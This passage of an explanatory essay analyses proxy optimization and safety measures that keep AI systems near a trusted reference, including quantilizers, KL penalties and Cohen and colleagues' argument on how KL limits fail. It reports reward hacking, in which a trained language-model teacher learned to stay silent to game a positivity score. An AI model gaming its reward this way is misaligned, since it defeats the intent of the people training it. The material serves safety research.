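A reviewer who has one excellent answer might check new answers by comparing them with it. In the quadratic model with N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.9, the proxy's maximizer has an estimated overlap of about 0.04 with the target's maximizer, x_H. A reviewer who requires an overlap of 0.5 would reject the proxy's maximizer even though it has 90% of the maximum value. If the reviewer compares coordinates without allowing for the model's symmetry, even a perfect answer can fail, because −x_H has the same value as x_H but differs from it in every coordinate.

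Bad answers can also pass the comparison, as in the earlier test where a system imitated the wording of the expected explanations without finding defects more precisely.

The reviewer could score the answer instead, but the score is another proxy. If it also has a correlation of 0.9 with the target, and its errors are independent of the first proxy's, the reviewer will give the first proxy's maximizer, on average, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the highest possible score. A reviewer who expected close to 100% would be disappointed, even though the option has 90% of the maximum value. If the reviewer's score had exactly the same errors as the first proxy, the option would get 100%, and the reviewer would learn nothing new.

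An independent score is more useful during the search. The average of the two scores has a correlation of

√2 ρ / √(1 + ρ²)

with the target, or 0.946 for ρ = 0.9. Maximizing this average therefore retains 94.6% of the value instead of 90%. One reply to Garrabrant's rocket question had a similar hope, that written specifications and human approval might be better aligned together than either is alone.

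### When familiarity is evidence

An unfamiliar option deserves more suspicion if the proxy is less accurate there. Suppose that target values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. A familiar option scores 9, and scores for options like it have errors with a standard deviation of 1. An unfamiliar option scores 10, but its error has a standard deviation of 3. If everything is normal, the expected target value is

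score × 9 / (9 + error variance),

which is 8.1 for the familiar option and 5 for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar option would need a score above 16.2 to be the better choice.

Language models can have this problem when training moves their outputs away from the kind their reward model learned from. Kwa and colleagues say the main purpose of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is to limit this.

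If engineers have compared a score with actual performance only for small bridges, a correlation of 0.9 gives them little reason to trust the score for a bridge ten times as long. The score's reliability depends on how similar a new bridge is to the ones they tested, which may be far from the best possible design.

But an option's unfamiliarity shouldn't count against it twice. In the example above, the expected values of 8.1 and 5 already account for the larger error. Subtracting a further penalty from the 5 because the option is unfamiliar would undervalue it, unless there were another reason to avoid uncertainty, such as a minimum value that the result must reach.

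### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Existing outcomes usually meet many requirements that people never think to mention. Suppose the buyer's current design works and meets 50 unwritten requirements, each of which depends on a different one of its 1,000 yes-or-no choices. A new design that changes 10 choices at random has about a 60% chance of still meeting every requirement. The chance falls to about 1 in 220 if it changes 100 choices, and to less than one in a quadrillion if it changes half of them, however high its score is.

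Location matters a great deal here, because the further a new design is from the working one, the more requirements it probably breaks. Until someone writes those requirements down, resemblance to the working design is the best available evidence that a new design meets them.

Other omitted concerns behave quite differently. Suppose that the omitted concern G is a random function of the same kind as the target, and that G, H and P are jointly normal with the same correlations at every option. By the same calculation as for value retained, G at the proxy's maximizer is on average a fraction

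correlation between G and P

of its own maximum. If G has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and is unrelated to the proxy's error, this fraction is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. At the target's own maximizer it would be 0.5. So G loses 10% of what it would have had there, whether the two maximizers are close together or perpendicular.

The proxy's error can also harm the omitted concern. Suppose G = −H′, where H′ is the noise in the standard pair. G is then unrelated to the target, but its correlation with the proxy is −0.44, so maximizing the proxy makes G much worse than a blind pick would. Distance doesn't show this either, because in the quadratic model the maximizers of the target and the proxy are equally unrelated whatever G is.

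### Two parties with distant ideals

Distance might seem to matter for conflict. If two people's ideal worlds have nothing in common, we might expect any compromise to be much worse than the ideal for at least one of them.

Suppose their objectives, U₁ and U₂, form a standard pair with correlation ρ. Their sum divided by √(2 + 2ρ) is a random function of the same kind, and its correlation with each objective is

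(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2).

When ρ = 0.9, maximizing the sum gives each party about 97.5% of its own maximum. In the linear case, the two ideals are about 26 degrees apart, and the compromise lies halfway between them. In a high-dimensional quadratic model, the two ideals and the compromise are all almost perpendicular to one another, but each party still gets about 97.5% of its maximum.

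If one party chose alone, it would get 100% of its possible value and the other would get 90%. Tossing a coin for control would give each an average of 95%, so both do better by maximizing the sum of their values, which gives each about 97.5%. Even if fighting caused no losses, a party would need more than about a 75% chance of winning to do better on average by fighting than by compromising.

More parties make little difference. If n objectives all have correlation ρ with one another, maximizing their sum gives each party

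√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

of its maximum, which never falls below 0.948 when ρ = 0.9.

The compromise is no use to someone who needs 99% of their maximum, and it works well only if the parties' objectives mostly agree. With ρ = −0.9, maximizing the sum gives each party only 22% of their maximum. In the quadratic model, the ideals are almost perpendicular to each other in this case too if the dimension is high enough, so the distance between them doesn't show how much each party would lose by compromising.

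### Staying close to a trusted reference

Measuring the distance to the ideal option requires knowing where it is, and someone who knew that wouldn't need a proxy. But we can measure how far a system's behavior departs from a trusted reference, such as what competent people usually do.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one method, quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer mixes imitation and optimization. It starts with a distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 1%, or some other fraction q.

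A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of a distribution of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. Taylor showed that its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing an action from the original distribution. If a person would cause a disaster in one task out of a million, a 1% quantilizer would cause it in at most one out of 10,000, even if the disaster has the highest possible utility under the utility function. No other strategy with this limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

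A quantilizer does well at the railway junction with 1,024 states, where maximizing the proxy causes a crash and the value retained is −1.25. If it starts from a uniform distribution over the states and picks from the top 1%, it causes that crash about 10% of the time, and the value retained averages 0.78. If it picks from the top 10%, it causes the crash about 1% of the time, and the average rises to 0.98. Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs like this, partly because such designs might be easier to redirect once people notice an error in the proxy.

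Quantilization works well here because a quarter of the states are as good as the best one. But in the original catalogue of 2^1000 designs, a 1% quantilizer that starts from blind picks chooses designs that score about 2.7 on average, when the highest score is 37.1. To reach 90% of the highest score, it would have to pick from the top 2^(−810) of designs, and the guarantee would then only limit harm to 2^810 times that of a blind pick. If the best options are extremely rare in the reference distribution, a quantilizer can't reach them and keep a useful guarantee.

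### How far should a quantilizer go?

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides what a designer wants into an explicit reward and an implicit one. In its pinball example, the explicit reward is the game's score, and the implicit reward penalizes trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The system is given only the explicit reward, but it can also learn from human demonstrations.

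Suppose the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k over the demonstrations. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction q of demonstrations, ranked by explicit reward, then has an average total reward of at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. For example, let the explicit rewards of the demonstrations be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let k = 0.1. Copying the demonstrations guarantees an average of −0.1, picking from the top 10% guarantees about 0.75, and picking from the top 1% guarantees only about −7.3. If k were 0.3, even the top 10% would guarantee less than copying. The right fraction therefore depends on how much the demonstrations lose in unmeasured ways.

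The guarantee requires an upper limit on the implicit reward. Without one, a few very good demonstrations could offset some terrible ones in the average, and selecting by explicit reward might pick the terrible ones. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

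Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high explicit reward but performed badly by the intended measure, and the quantilizers did better. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat imitation at controlling a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the mountain-car environment and in pinball, the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones and learned from samples of behavior, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that it is a weak guide to performance in practice.

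MIRI also lists repeated decisions among the known weaknesses of quantilizers. If a 1% quantilizer chooses separately at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^20 times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. Quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions in the reference distribution tend to have very high or very low utility.

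*Embedded Agency* (2019) also questions where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error or choose an acceptable risk. It adds that making q smaller seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly, and that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its own method when it modifies itself or builds other agents. MIRI's answer to a related worry is that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the reference distribution treats this as bizarre, but that helps only if the distribution does make such actions rare. A commenter in a discussion hosted by Forethought, a research organization, also calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

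### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers more often use the KL penalty, which also needs a trusted reference policy. The KL divergence of a new policy from the reference policy is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and the reference policy's, taken over the actions the new policy chooses. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

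A limit on KL divergence constrains rare actions less strictly than a quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action one time in a billion. A new policy that takes it 1% of the time and otherwise acts like the reference policy has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. A 1% quantilizer can have a divergence of 4.6 nats, but it takes the disastrous action at most one time in ten million. As with overlap, which behavior is ruled out by staying close depends on how distance is measured.

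A finite limit on KL divergence gives one firm guarantee, which is that the policy never takes an action the reference policy never takes. Any such action would make the divergence infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this guarantee is weak when the reference is a learned imitation of trusted people instead of the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitation is uncertain what the people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.

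The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the people's behavior. Each hypothesis is a program, and shorter programs get more weight. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, then predicts that the people will pursue the reward almost perfectly. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. Because the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit all the data equally well. If the second needs 30 extra bits, it therefore has about a billionth of the first one's weight, and an agent can adopt the behavior it predicts with a total divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats.

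More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also had a language model, Mixtral, play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was an automatic measure of how positive the student's replies were. They limited KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Establishing this pattern used most of the 20 nats early in the conversation, and continuing it used very little. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original teacher better than the 20-nat one 89% of the time,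 and better than the 10-nat one 85% of the time.

In longer conversations, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often, although its average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per token. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem. In particular, it doesn't show that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple, a step in their argument.

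They propose a more cautious imitation as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted people. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, no action gets a higher probability than the people themselves would give it, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitation is at least as strict as the same limit applied to the people. An earlier result suggests that requests for help would become rarer over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitation for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping a system close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.
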